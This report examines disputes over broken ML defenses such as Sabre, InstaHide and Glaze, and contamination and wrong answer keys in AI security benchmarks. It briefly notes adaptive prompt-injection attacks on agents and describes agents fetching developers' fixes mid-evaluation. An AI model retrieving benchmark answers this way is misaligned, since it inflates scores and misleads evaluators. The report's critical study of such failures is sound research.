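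Such tests are difficult to repeat because most teams keep their adaptive attack programs private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues could find only one public, reproducible program. It broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on an older Gemini model with its usual protections on, while a version of their own attack broke 6 within 25 tries. A developer who relied on the public program to test a defense would have run a weaker test than Google ran in private.

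## How are disputes over a broken defense settled?

After a critic breaks a defense, its inventors may still dispute the result. They can reply that the critic attacked an unfinished version or a use they never intended, or that weak protection is better than none. Nobody in the field has the job of ruling on such replies, so a dispute can continue long after the evidence is available.

### Sabre and the missing component

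The Sabre defense filters and reconstructs each input before it reaches a classifier, to remove anything an attacker has added. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) reported high accuracy under attack and was accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading computer security conference.

Two weeks before the conference, on 6 May, Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, argued that one of the reported results was impossible for any classifier. The test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Sabre supposedly kept more than 60% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. But every pixel value x satisfies

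$$|x-0.5|\le 0.5$$

so that attacker can turn any digit into the same plain grey square. Whatever label the classifier gives the square, it will be right for only about one digit in ten. No defense can do much better than 10% under those rules, and a referee could have worked this out from the published graph.

Diallo and Patras also reported 94% accuracy under attack in a test where Sabre got 83% with no attack. They said the defense removes noise, which makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini answered that an attacker who did nothing would then leave accuracy lower than the attack in the paper did, so the attack must have been very weak.

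When Carlini fixed the one line of evaluation code that was masking the gradient, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

This account of the private exchanges comes from Carlini. The authors replied that their first public code was incomplete. They released a new version with an extra component, which they said they had left out of the paper for lack of space because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini changed one line of the new version and broke that too. The authors then said that the defense needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, but they supplied neither code nor a description. Carlini e-mailed them six times in six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help. After several exchanges the chairs had obtained nothing new, and he published.

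The conference still gave Diallo and Patras a slot on its second day and published their paper in the proceedings. A website that reviews conference talks with AI calls the defense "genuinely impactful and well-engineered" and doesn't mention the break. The missing code arrived around 27 May, after the conference, with about 300 lines of changes. Carlini disabled one line and broke the defense again. "I'm tired of this whole saga", he wrote, adding that no one would learn anything new from the latest break. He last revised the written critique on 1 July.

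### InstaHide and its public challenge

Hospitals that want to train a model together may not be allowed to share their patients' scans. In *InstaHide* (2020), Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song and two colleagues at Princeton proposed disguising the images and training on the disguised versions. Each disguised image m is a blend of two private images and k − 2 public ones, with the sign of every pixel flipped or kept at random:

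$$m=\sigma\circ\Big(\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\sum_{i=3}^{k}\lambda_i u_i\Big)$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the private images, the u's are public images, the λ's are random weights that sum to 1, and σ is a random +1 or −1 for each pixel. The method blends the private images' labels with the same weights, so an ordinary training program can learn from the result. In the team's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.3%. Differential privacy, an older method with a mathematical guarantee, reached 72.0%.

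InstaHide had no such guarantee. Its inventors conjectured that extracting significant information about the private images would take about N^(k−2) steps, where N is the number of public images available for blending. They had tried to break it and failed, so they invited others to try. *InstaHide Challenge* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules. Contestants got 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones, with k = 6, and had to recover the originals.

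Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered recognisable copies of all 100 private images in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They found that the random signs gave no privacy, because an attacker can ignore them, and that blending in more images made their attack stronger. The organisers held the originals, so they could score the results on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. Two versions of the general attack scored 0.90 and 0.79 against the closer of the two private images in each blend. Another attack scored 0.98 by exploiting a weak random number generator in the challenge's code. Huang and colleagues fairly described this as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in the idea.

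InstaHide received a prize after critics had already attacked it. According to a log in Carlini (2020), *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, the critics sent the inventors a draft on 3 November and code for the random-number attack a week later. They asked on 18 and 30 November why the challenge website didn't list the attack, but got no answer. On 3 December they also submitted the general attack. That week InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, which was worth $50,000 and had drawn 208 proposals, according to Schultz (2020), *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. Carlini complained publicly on 5 December, and the solutions were on the website a day later.

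Huang and colleagues had by then replied in a blog post that they never meant InstaHide to be "a mission-critical encryption like RSA", the kind that protects online payments. Carlini called this moving the goalposts, since the paper had given no such warning. Huang and colleagues also doubted that the attack was cheap enough to matter, but Carlini put the cost of renting the processors at less than $20.

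Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) defend their scheme more carefully in *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data*, a set of slides they updated after the attack. They point out that the attacker had the labels as well as the images, and 50 disguised versions of each private image. They also note that the attack slows down as the collection grows, and would need more than 2,000 processor-hours for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. At Carlini's prices that is about $3,300, which wouldn't deter an attacker who seriously wanted a hospital's scans.

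The slides also contain a new, far weaker conjecture that recovering n private images takes more than n³ steps. With a million public images and k = 6, the old conjecture implied that recovery would take (10⁶)⁴, or 10²⁴, steps. For the challenge's 100 private images, the new one implies only that it takes more than 100³, or a million, steps.

Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that cropping, rotating or shifting the private images before disguising them was enough to defeat the 2020 attack. They then built an attack that recovers images despite those changes, and from far fewer than 50 disguised versions of each. Their result partly vindicates the inventors, who had said that variants of the scheme would escape the first attack, but it also shows that escaping the first attack gave little protection. Neither attack directly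 tests the setting that the inventors say they had mainly in mind, in which hospitals keep even the disguised images to themselves and share only the resulting model updates.

Carlini and colleagues had also tried to answer the question for all such schemes by defining privacy as a game. An attacker sees one disguised image and has to tell which of two originals with the same label went into it. If the disguise were perfect, the attacker could only guess and would be right half the time. They proved that if models can learn enough unrelated things from the disguised images, the attacker will nearly always win. Roughly, the attacker can train the same models and compare their predictions for the disguised image with the facts about each original.

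The theorem didn't end the argument, because the inventors had never sought that much privacy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that InstaHide doesn't hide that a photograph shows a dog, but they hope it hides enough of the rest. The challenge settled more than the theorem did, because the inventors had fixed in advance what contestants had to recover. It settled only the case it described, though. Later in December, Song told Schultz that a secure system "is not something that you can break or not break", and that what matters is how quickly someone can break it. That view is reasonable, but it requires a figure for that speed, and the only one available had just turned out to be wrong.

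### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago, make small changes to an artist's pictures before the artist posts them online. Glaze makes it harder for an AI model to pick up the artist's style, while Nightshade tries to corrupt the model by getting it to link the style with unrelated concepts (University of Cambridge, 2025). Unlike the other two defenses, these tools had a large public following when critics tested them.

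In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and similar protections against style copying, which people had downloaded millions of times. Ordinary techniques, such as enlarging a picture with off-the-shelf software, badly weakened the protections. The researchers asked people to compare the imitations and concluded that a copier could easily get past every existing tool. They said the tools gave artists a false sense of security.

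A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) also targeted Nightshade. The system learns from publicly available examples what the added changes look like, then detects and removes them. The University of Cambridge reports that it recognised Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. Detection alone might have suited many artists, because a company that only wanted to avoid corrupting its model would leave their work out. Removal hurts them because it makes the pictures usable for training again.

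The Chicago team had conceded much of this in advance. It warns on its websites that neither tool is likely to be future-proof and that Glaze is not a cure-all. It describes Nightshade's purpose as raising the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying artists for a licence becomes the sensible choice. On that view, a successful attack is an expected cost of training on unlicensed pictures and doesn't refute the team's claims.

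The strength of this reply depends on how much effort it takes to remove the protection. If a company needs specialists and weeks of work to clean its data, even an imperfect tool can still affect whether it uses the images. Hönig and colleagues found that removal took little effort, which weakens the argument for companies that already process images in bulk. But their study and the one by Foerster's team tested how well protection can be removed by someone who tries, and neither measured how many companies do. Artists still benefit if some companies skip protected work instead of cleaning it.

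The stronger case against partial protection is that an artist can't take back a posted picture. A software company can send its customers a better version after a break, but an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, as *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) points out, because anyone who saved a copy can wait for a method that removes the protection. A weak tool therefore does harm if it persuades people to post work they would otherwise have kept offline, but it does little harm to those who have to post their work anyway to find customers. Nobody seems to know how many of the tools' users are in each group.

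In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said that artists need to hear that they are still at risk, and called for collaboration on better tools. The critics didn't ask artists to give up on protection, and their position is close to the developers' own caveats. The two sides differ mainly over how prominent the warning should be, and another attack won't resolve that. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) still described the protection as false more than a year after Hönig and colleagues had done so.

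### Who has to prove what

Carlini worked on all three attacks. He broke Sabre by himself and co-authored the InstaHide attack and the study by Hönig and colleagues. In the Sabre post, he counts more than 30 published defenses that he has broken, and offers dinner to anyone who breaks the next one at a top security conference before he does. These disputes went as far as they did partly because one critic was unusually persistent. Presumably, other broken defenses have not faced such a critic and are still accepted as sound.

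His argument about the burden of proof is an analogy. If a stranger claimed to have solved a famous problem in mathematics, any referee would be suspicious and call in an expert. So many defenses against adversarial examples have failed that a new one deserves the same treatment. A referee can be this strict without demanding proof, which would mean rejecting every defense because, as Herley points out, no test can prove security. Sabre could have checked its graph against the grey square, and InstaHide could have stated what an attacker would have to recover, and with how much computing power, for the scheme to count as broken.

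The second failure is worse for critics. Carlini complained that because the InstaHide paper never defined privacy, an attacker had to propose a definition before breaking it, and the inventors could always reply that they had meant a different one. He credited them with careful experiments and code that others should imitate, but these didn't help because the experiments had no stated claim to test. The public challenge supplied a claim, but by his account it appeared four months after the paper was in circulation.

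Critics should also show that they tested a defense correctly. In a 2018 talk on the nine image defenses they had examined with Wagner, Athalye and Carlini (2018) asked whether their own evaluation was correct. They answered that they had reproduced each paper's original result with its own weak attack, shown the authors their results and published their code. Reproducing the original result matters most. If a critic's copy of a defense fails, the copy may be faulty, and only a match with the published figures under the published attack rules that out.

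Showing authors the results before publication is a courtesy, and it also gives them a chance to catch the critic's mistakes. Carlini's post of 5 December 2020 criticized the InstaHide team for not withdrawing from the prize. Two days later he added that the team had told the committee about the attack, and that the judges had known about it when they made the award. One more question before publication would have prevented the mistake, though the team had not answered his last two messages of November.

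People who find flaws in commercial software usually warn the maker and wait for a repair before publishing, so that criminals can't use the flaw in the meantime. That reason hardly applies to a research defense that nobody has installed. It does apply to Glaze, but delay also harms artists, who keep posting pictures that no later repair can protect. A short, fixed notice period seems right in both cases. It gives authors time to catch an error, and they can't extend it by promising code. For Sabre, the conference was effectively the deadline. By then Carlini had waited six weeks for a fix, which arrived three weeks later.

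The hardest disagreement is over whether a repaired defense is still the one in the paper. Diallo and Patras held that the missing component was a detail. Carlini replied that if the defense fails without the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component doesn't matter, adding it can't answer the attack. On a charitable reading, the authors had used the component all along and forgot to publish it, so the claim hadn't changed, although nobody could have reproduced it from the paper. Anyone could test this by checking whether the new code gives the published figures under the published attack. But no repair could make the figure of more than 60% on MNIST correct, because the grey square defeats every possible version of Sabre.

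## How do contamination and wrong answer keys distort security benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, so anyone can compare two systems by running both on it. The comparison is fair only if the answer key is correct and the systems don't have the answers beforehand. Security benchmarks are at particular risk because researchers mostly build them from old vulnerabilities, whose descriptions and fixes are already public.

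Four faults are common, and they don't all push scores in the same direction:

- Test items in the training data raise the score of any model that remembers them.
- Answers within reach during the test, on the web or in a project's files, raise the score of any agent that finds them.
- Wrong ground truth, such as safe code labelled as vulnerable, rewards systems that repeat the mistake and penalises those that don't, so it can move a score either way.
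- Faulty tests raise scores if they accept bad answers and lower them if they reject valid ones.

Remembering an answer and looking it up both count as contamination. To see what memory alone can do, suppose that a model can fix 40% of the flaws it has never seen, and that it has memorised the fixes for 25 of the 100 flaws in a benchmark. Its expected score is

$$\frac{25\times 1+75\times 0.4}{100}=55\%$$

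If a model has memorised a share m of the items and solves a share p of the rest, memorisation inflates its score by m(1 − p). For the same m, weaker models therefore gain more. On a 100-item benchmark with 25 memorised fixes, a model that can fix 80% of unseen flaws gains 5 points, while one that can fix 40% gains 15. The weaker model then scores 55% and ranks above a model that scored 50% without memorising any fixes.

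### Did the model already know the answer?

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it, some of which are blatant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relays a finding from OpenAI's audits of general coding benchmarks that leading models could reproduce details of a solution word for word when given only the task's identifier, which is not enough information to work out a fix.

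Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, looked for subtler traces in SEC-bench, a set of 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs that agents have to patch. They compared each agent's patch with the one that the program's developers had written, using the score

$$0.3\,B(\Delta_r,\Delta_c)+0.3\,B_w(\Delta_r,\Delta_c)+0.2\,S(C_r,C_c)+0.2\,D(C_r,C_c)$$

Here Δ_r is the developers' patch, Δ_c is the agent's, and C_r and C_c are the code around them. B measures the overlap in wording, and B_w does the same but gives extra weight to programming keywords. S measures how closely the surrounding code matches in structure, and D measures how closely it matches in the way data moves through it. The comparison ignores comments and the text of error messages, which an agent can easily vary. Shen and colleagues treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation.

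By that standard, 22% to 28% of the patches from three agents were probably memorised, with an average of 25%. When the same models got only the vulnerable code, without the rest of the project or any tools, the average was 11%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the fix, though they acknowledge that they can't trace any patch to the training data. The context could also help a model work out the fix for itself, and two competent programmers will often add the same bounds check in the same place.

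Even on the worst assumption, memory explains little of the top score on SEC-bench. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks, or about 292 of 300. If all 66 of its suspicious patches were pure recall and all of them passed, it still passed 226 of the other 234, which is 96.6%. (It may have half-remembered some of those fixes too, without reproducing them closely enough to be noticed.)

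A membership inference attack estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts the words. To test such an attack, researchers need some texts that were in the data and some that were not. WikiMIA, a popular test, uses Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 as the first group and articles about events from 2023 onwards as the second.

Anyone can separate texts that were in a model's training data from texts that were not by looking for dates. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr tried simple methods like this on eight published test sets and beat the best attacks without querying a model. Meeus and colleagues showed in the same year that a classifier that only counted words could also tell the two groups apart. When Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the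 same sources in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), most attacks did barely better than guessing. The published success rates had largely measured differences in date and style.

The attacks can still do better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many models on random halves of a collection, so that chance alone decided which texts each model was trained on. In practical settings, their attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also needed many specially trained comparison models. This makes it too weak and too expensive for a benchmark's owner to use to check whether a commercial model was trained on a particular item.

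The same confusion can arise when comparing a model's scores on an old benchmark and on fresh tasks. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) discusses a finding that models were much better at naming the right file for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a general coding benchmark, than for tasks from elsewhere. Memorization could explain the gap, but so could differences in the projects, the length of the bug reports or the complexity of the fixes. The paper proposes comparing each benchmark task with similar tasks from the same project, chosen before anyone sees the results.

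### Answers left within reach

An agent with web access doesn't need to remember a fix. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, describes a study at Northwestern University that tested agents on 112 real security bugs. One agent with web search fetched the developers' own fix within its first four actions, and later cited the page. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. In an early version of the set-up, an agent read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly. (Agents also appear to have used the developers' fixes in some runs of 1Password's study of AI-written patches.)

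When an agent finds the fix in the project's history, its score measures how well it finds existing fixes, a skill that doesn't help with a flaw nobody has fixed yet. Calling all such searches cheating would be unfair, because a human developer would search the history too, and the researchers had left the answer there.

Benchmark designers can prevent most of this contamination by restricting agents' tools, but doing so has a downside. Shen and colleagues turned off web search. Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, who built a small patching benchmark on his own, gave his agents no general command line so that they couldn't search a project's history. He concedes that this may handicap models used to having one. Two of the five models he tested kept trying to run commands with a tool that didn't exist.

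### Patches that stop only one crash

SEC-bench passes a patch if the program no longer crashes on the one input known to crash it. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, in which the compiler prepared a function's arguments wrongly and another component crashed when it tried to read them. The developers corrected the compiler, whereas the agent added a check at the point of the crash, which was enough to pass. With the agent's patch, similar inputs could still crash the program by another route, and some others would silently produce wrong results.

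Shen and colleagues responded by building PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 projects. They picked old flaws whose fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so that an agent couldn't just patch the place where the program failed. To counter memorised fixes, they moved each flaw into the newest version of the project that could still contain it, then renamed variables and rearranged the code so that the old patch no longer applied. They also checked each reference patch by hand and removed tasks where the developers' official fix had missed the cause.

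They also made the scoring stricter. For each task, they used fuzzing to generate more inputs that triggered the flaw, along with harmless inputs. A patch had to stop every crash, give the same output as the reference patch on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. The table shows the effect on four of the 11 agents and on the average of all 11.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops all the crashes found | Also preserves normal behaviour (solved) |
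|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The usual check therefore overstated the average success rate by a factor of 1.83. It also ranked the agents incorrectly. GPT-5 was fourth at stopping the original crash but eighth at solving tasks, behind a Gemini model that had stopped far fewer crashes. All the agents failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the best agent's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

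The fall in scores appears to come from the stricter scoring, not the countermeasures against memorisation. Codex stopped the original crash in 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of the PatchBench tasks, where the flaws were disguised and it could no longer reuse the old patches. PatchBench is strong evidence that a single crashing input is a poor test of a patch, but weak evidence about how much memorisation had inflated earlier results.

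Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that are hard to locate, so the 59% is also not a success rate for vulnerabilities in general. Wheeler's guide for software developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, already repeats the 59% and the 67 unsolved tasks. It describes the benchmark as covering a variety of C and C++ vulnerabilities but leaves out how they were selected. The omission does little harm, because his advice not to assume that AI can fix everything doesn't depend on the exact figure.

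The stricter checks still let some bad patches through. Shen and colleagues read the accepted patches and found that about 7% of those from Codex left part of the flaw in place, which would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%. To see whether the checks had also wrongly rejected good patches, they examined 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs and found that all 18 deserved to fail.

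### When the answer key is wrong

Patching benchmarks can run the program to test a patch. In vulnerability detection, a model reads code and decides whether it is vulnerable, and its score depends entirely on the benchmark's labels. Older collections labelled functions as vulnerable if developers had changed them in a security fix. But developers often tidy up unrelated code at the same time, so many harmless functions were labelled vulnerable. Some functions also appeared in both the training and the test data.

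Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove these faults, and described it in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed by the fix, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. They also removed duplicates and tested models on code newer than their training code. One model's F1 score, which combines the share of flaws it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 68.26% on BigVul, an older collection, and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to labels and how much to duplicates.

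Later work suggests that better labels are not enough. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse et al., 2024) examined functions from popular collections and found that in almost every case, nobody could tell whether a function was vulnerable without knowing how the rest of the program called it. Models could still get high scores from word counts, as in the membership tests, so they must have been relying on something other than the flaw.

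EVMbench avoids that problem by giving agents whole projects. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it on 18 February 2026 to test agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It had 120 serious vulnerabilities from 40 audits, mostly public contests to find flaws. Agents had to detect the flaws, patch them, or exploit some of them in an isolated copy. The best agents detected 45.6% of the flaws and scored 72.2% at exploiting.

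Twelve days later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a critique of EVMbench. Most of the audits dated from 2024 and 2025, and the training data of the best models ran to May or August 2025, so the models had probably seen some of the audit reports. EVMbench blocked web access during the test, but this doesn't remove reports already in a model's training data. The company then reviewed only entries newer than August 2025 and judged four "high-severity" vulnerabilities invalid.

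Its reasons are specific enough for any competent programmer to check. One entry describes an attacker draining deposits by making a subtraction go below zero and wrap round to a huge number, but the contract's version of its programming language cancels the transaction when that happens. Another describes an attacker cancelling the same order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation clears a field that the second needs to succeed.

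All four entries come from contracts for Tempo, a payment blockchain, and not from the public contests. The benchmark's designers had added the Tempo contracts partly to extend it to payments. Because the code was new, models were unlikely to have memorised the answers, but fewer outsiders had looked at the findings. Old public vulnerabilities are better checked but more likely to be in the training data, and anyone who builds a benchmark from recent code has to do more of the checking themselves.

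In Paradigm's launch post, *EVMbench*, Yukseloglu (2026) promised an "answer key" for each task to verify that it could be solved. That promise is hard to reconcile with an exploit that doesn't work, unless the four entries counted only towards detection. In detection tasks, a language model judge compares the agent's report with the list of known flaws. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) gave this judge 120 wrong findings, and it accepted only three. But even an accurate judge can't detect errors in the list, so it will mark down an agent that correctly decides the code is safe when the list wrongly includes a flaw.

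OpenZeppelin says four bad entries are enough to reorder a leaderboard, which is true of the middle of the table but not the top. Peng and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and software on 120 flaws. The best detected 57 and the next best 45, a gap too wide for four entries to close. But 20 of the 26 scored between 25 and 35, so four entries could change their order considerably.

OpenAI's figures have since changed. By July 2026, *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), still dated 18 February, listed 117 vulnerabilities and a best exploit score of 71.0%, with no explanation or correction notice. Removing three of the four disputed entries would account for the 117, but there may be another explanation. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), an article on the re-test by Peng and colleagues, includes no reply from OpenAI or Paradigm. In September, *Demystifying Agent Skills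 for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) still scored agents against all 120 vulnerabilities.

OpenZeppelin sells audits by human experts and ended its critique by previewing its own AI security work, so it has an interest in the outcome. That interest is a reason to check the four findings, but not to dismiss them. Zhou, who co-wrote the re-test, co-founded BlockSec, another blockchain security company, and concludes that AI can't replace human auditors.

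The re-test gives less support to the worry about memorisation than its framing suggests. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. If memorisation had inflated the EVMbench scores, detection rates should have fallen on these attacks. Detection instead rose for seven of the eight agents, and the best went from 47.5% to 65.0%. The new cases may have been easier because each had only one flaw to find, so the result neither demonstrates memorisation nor rules it out.

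Exploitation, by contrast, failed in all 110 attempts. On social media, Zhou compared this 0% with EVMbench's 72%. But the new test was designed to be harder, because agents had to gather the blockchain's current state, prepare the tokens and finish with a profit without hints. The gap could come from that difficulty, contamination or both.

### Tests that reject a correct fix

A flaw can usually be fixed in several ways, and a test written for one fix may fail the others. In the Northwestern study, an agent wrote a correct fix, but it also wrote its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the fix counted as a failure. General coding benchmarks have had the same trouble on a larger scale. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) dropped that benchmark because of leaked answers and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.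 Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

The correction to CVE-Bench shows how overly narrow tests can go unnoticed. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) For this benchmark, described in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) asked five models to fix 20 flaws in Python projects, each under three sets of instructions, for 60 runs per model. Many of the official fixes had come without tests, so he had Claude Sonnet write them from the flaw's description, the old code and the fix. He then checked that each test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. That check can't reveal a test that is too narrow, because it runs the test on only one correct fix, the official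 one.

On 28 May 2026 he added a dated note to the page. Five of the security tests had rejected valid alternative fixes, and correcting them raised the models' success rates by 3 to 7 points, or two to four more successful runs per model. The ranking stayed the same, with the best model at 50%. But all four comparisons between an OpenAI model and one from the company Poolside became statistically significant, when none had been before.

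That last result is weaker than the note suggests. The printed p-values, from 0.015 to 0.040, match a one-sided test, which is appropriate only if he had predicted which company's models would win. The usual two-sided version gives 0.029, 0.034, 0.055 and 0.081, so two of the four comparisons are not significant at the 0.05 level. The p-values also assume that the 60 runs are independent, although they cover only 20 flaws. With so few tasks, a handful of bad tests can determine whether a difference looks real.

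At least three benchmarks are named CVE-Bench, so a citation of the correction is ambiguous unless it specifies which one. *CVE-Bench* (Kang, 2025) tests whether agents can exploit critical flaws, which they did in 10% to 15% of cases at the time. Another *CVE-Bench* (Wang, Liu and Xiao) covers the repair of 509 vulnerabilities. The five faulty tests were in neither of these benchmarks.

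## What happened when a study of AI-written security patches was challenged?

On 6 August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password launched a research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, with a study of how well AI models repair security flaws. Trade publications reported that more than half of AI-written patches fail. By late September, three outside critics had publicly criticized the study in detail, and in October 1Password revised its account of the study. The critics could test more than critics usually can because the lab had released its patches and code.

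### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each flaw had to be serious, and recent enough that the models were unlikely to have been trained on the fix. The oldest became public on 26 March 2026 and the newest on 12 May. To exclude easy repairs, the study also required that the developers' own fix touch several files, functions or code paths.

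The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, and free exploration. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which differed in style, detail and accuracy. With 20 tries at each combination of mode and prompt, each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480 across the two models and six vulnerabilities. The lab then excluded 400 tries in which the model appeared to have looked up the developers' fix.

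The table shows the outcomes for the other 6,080, using the breakdown in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw and changes nothing else (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Does not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixes the flaw but adds a new one | 2.3% |
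| Does not fix the flaw and adds a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% reported in the headlines, apart from rounding. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). In Spring AI, for example, a harmful input could reach a component that runs whatever expression it receives. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which stops the known attack, but a differently written attack could still reach the component. A sound repair would replace the component with a restricted version.

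### What the headlines left out

In their abstract, Mierczuk and colleagues describe the six flaws as "high-complexity". The lab's own summary page, 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, omits that limit and applies the 54% to "AI-generated patches" in general. The page can also be read to mean that 20% of successful fixes change the program's behaviour. The 20.1% is a share of all patches, and the same patches make up 44% of those that fixed the flaw without adding another.

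Headlines were just as broad. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) and *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) both appeared within two days of the release. noze's *Model-generated patches* had a more careful headline, which included the 26% figure and the condition that behaviour stays the same.

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted that the flaws were complex and warned that 1Password's study had not covered newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos. But it gave the success rate as 47%, which does not match the published categories. Clean fixes were 26.0%, or 46.1% if fixes that changed behaviour are included. The article's next paragraph quotes the researchers' definition of success, under which the correct figure is 26%. CyberScoop also likened the study to one by the security company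 Veracode, in which models introduced a common type of vulnerability in 44% of tests. The comparable figure in 1Password's study was 4.5%.

That article did not mention that some of the prompts contained wrong advice, that the models sometimes could not test their work, or that the models had graded the patches themselves.

TechRadar repeated a stronger claim from the paper, that an AI patch no person has reviewed has a "net-negative" expected value. The study's percentages don't establish this. A failed patch usually leaves the program about as exposed as it was, and by the lab's own count, patches fixed the original vulnerability more than ten times as often as they introduced a new one (48.4% against 4.5%). The claim could still be right if unwanted changes in behaviour do enough harm, or if people stop worrying about a flaw that is still there, but supporting it would require separate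 estimates of those harms.

### The models graded the patches

Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session and then graded the other model's. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two verdicts to compensate for a systematic difference in how the models graded their own work. Davi Ottenheimer objected, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), that any blind spot in the models then carries over into the score. The study's paper confirms that the patches were graded this way, and the objection is sound because averaging can cancel biases that differ between the two models but can't correct a mistake they both make.

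The lab had compared some of the grades with its own human review. Trail of Bits (2026), a security consultancy that published a critique on 15 September, cites three figures from that comparison. A model grading its own patch agreed with the human reviewers on which of the five outcomes applied in 65.9% of cases. Agreement was 87.7% on whether the original flaw was gone and 70.5% on whether the patch had introduced new bugs. Ottenheimer cites only the 65.9% and concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three. That is true of the five-way verdict, but in some of those cases the graders only confused a clean fix with one that changed the program's behaviour, and they did much better on the basic question of whether the original flaw was gone.

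The 65.9% may also overstate or understate the error in the headline figure. It describes models grading themselves, whereas the headline figure averages both graders, which gave different verdicts on 36.8% of the patches. The lab also used disagreements between the graders to choose cases for human review. If such cases made up much of the comparison, the graders were probably more accurate on the rest.

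The kernel developers' fix for the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, served as the reference for grading, but it contained an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one item too many or too few. Mierczuk and colleagues themselves found 248 patches that repeated the error, and the automated graders had caught 24 of them. Both critics cite the same passage of the paper for these counts.

The 224 patches that the graders missed are 3.7% of the 6,080. Even if the graders had passed every one as a clean fix, the headline clean-fix rate would fall only from 26% to about 22%. The rate of new vulnerabilities changes more in proportion, rising from 4.5% to about 8.2% when the missed patches are counted.

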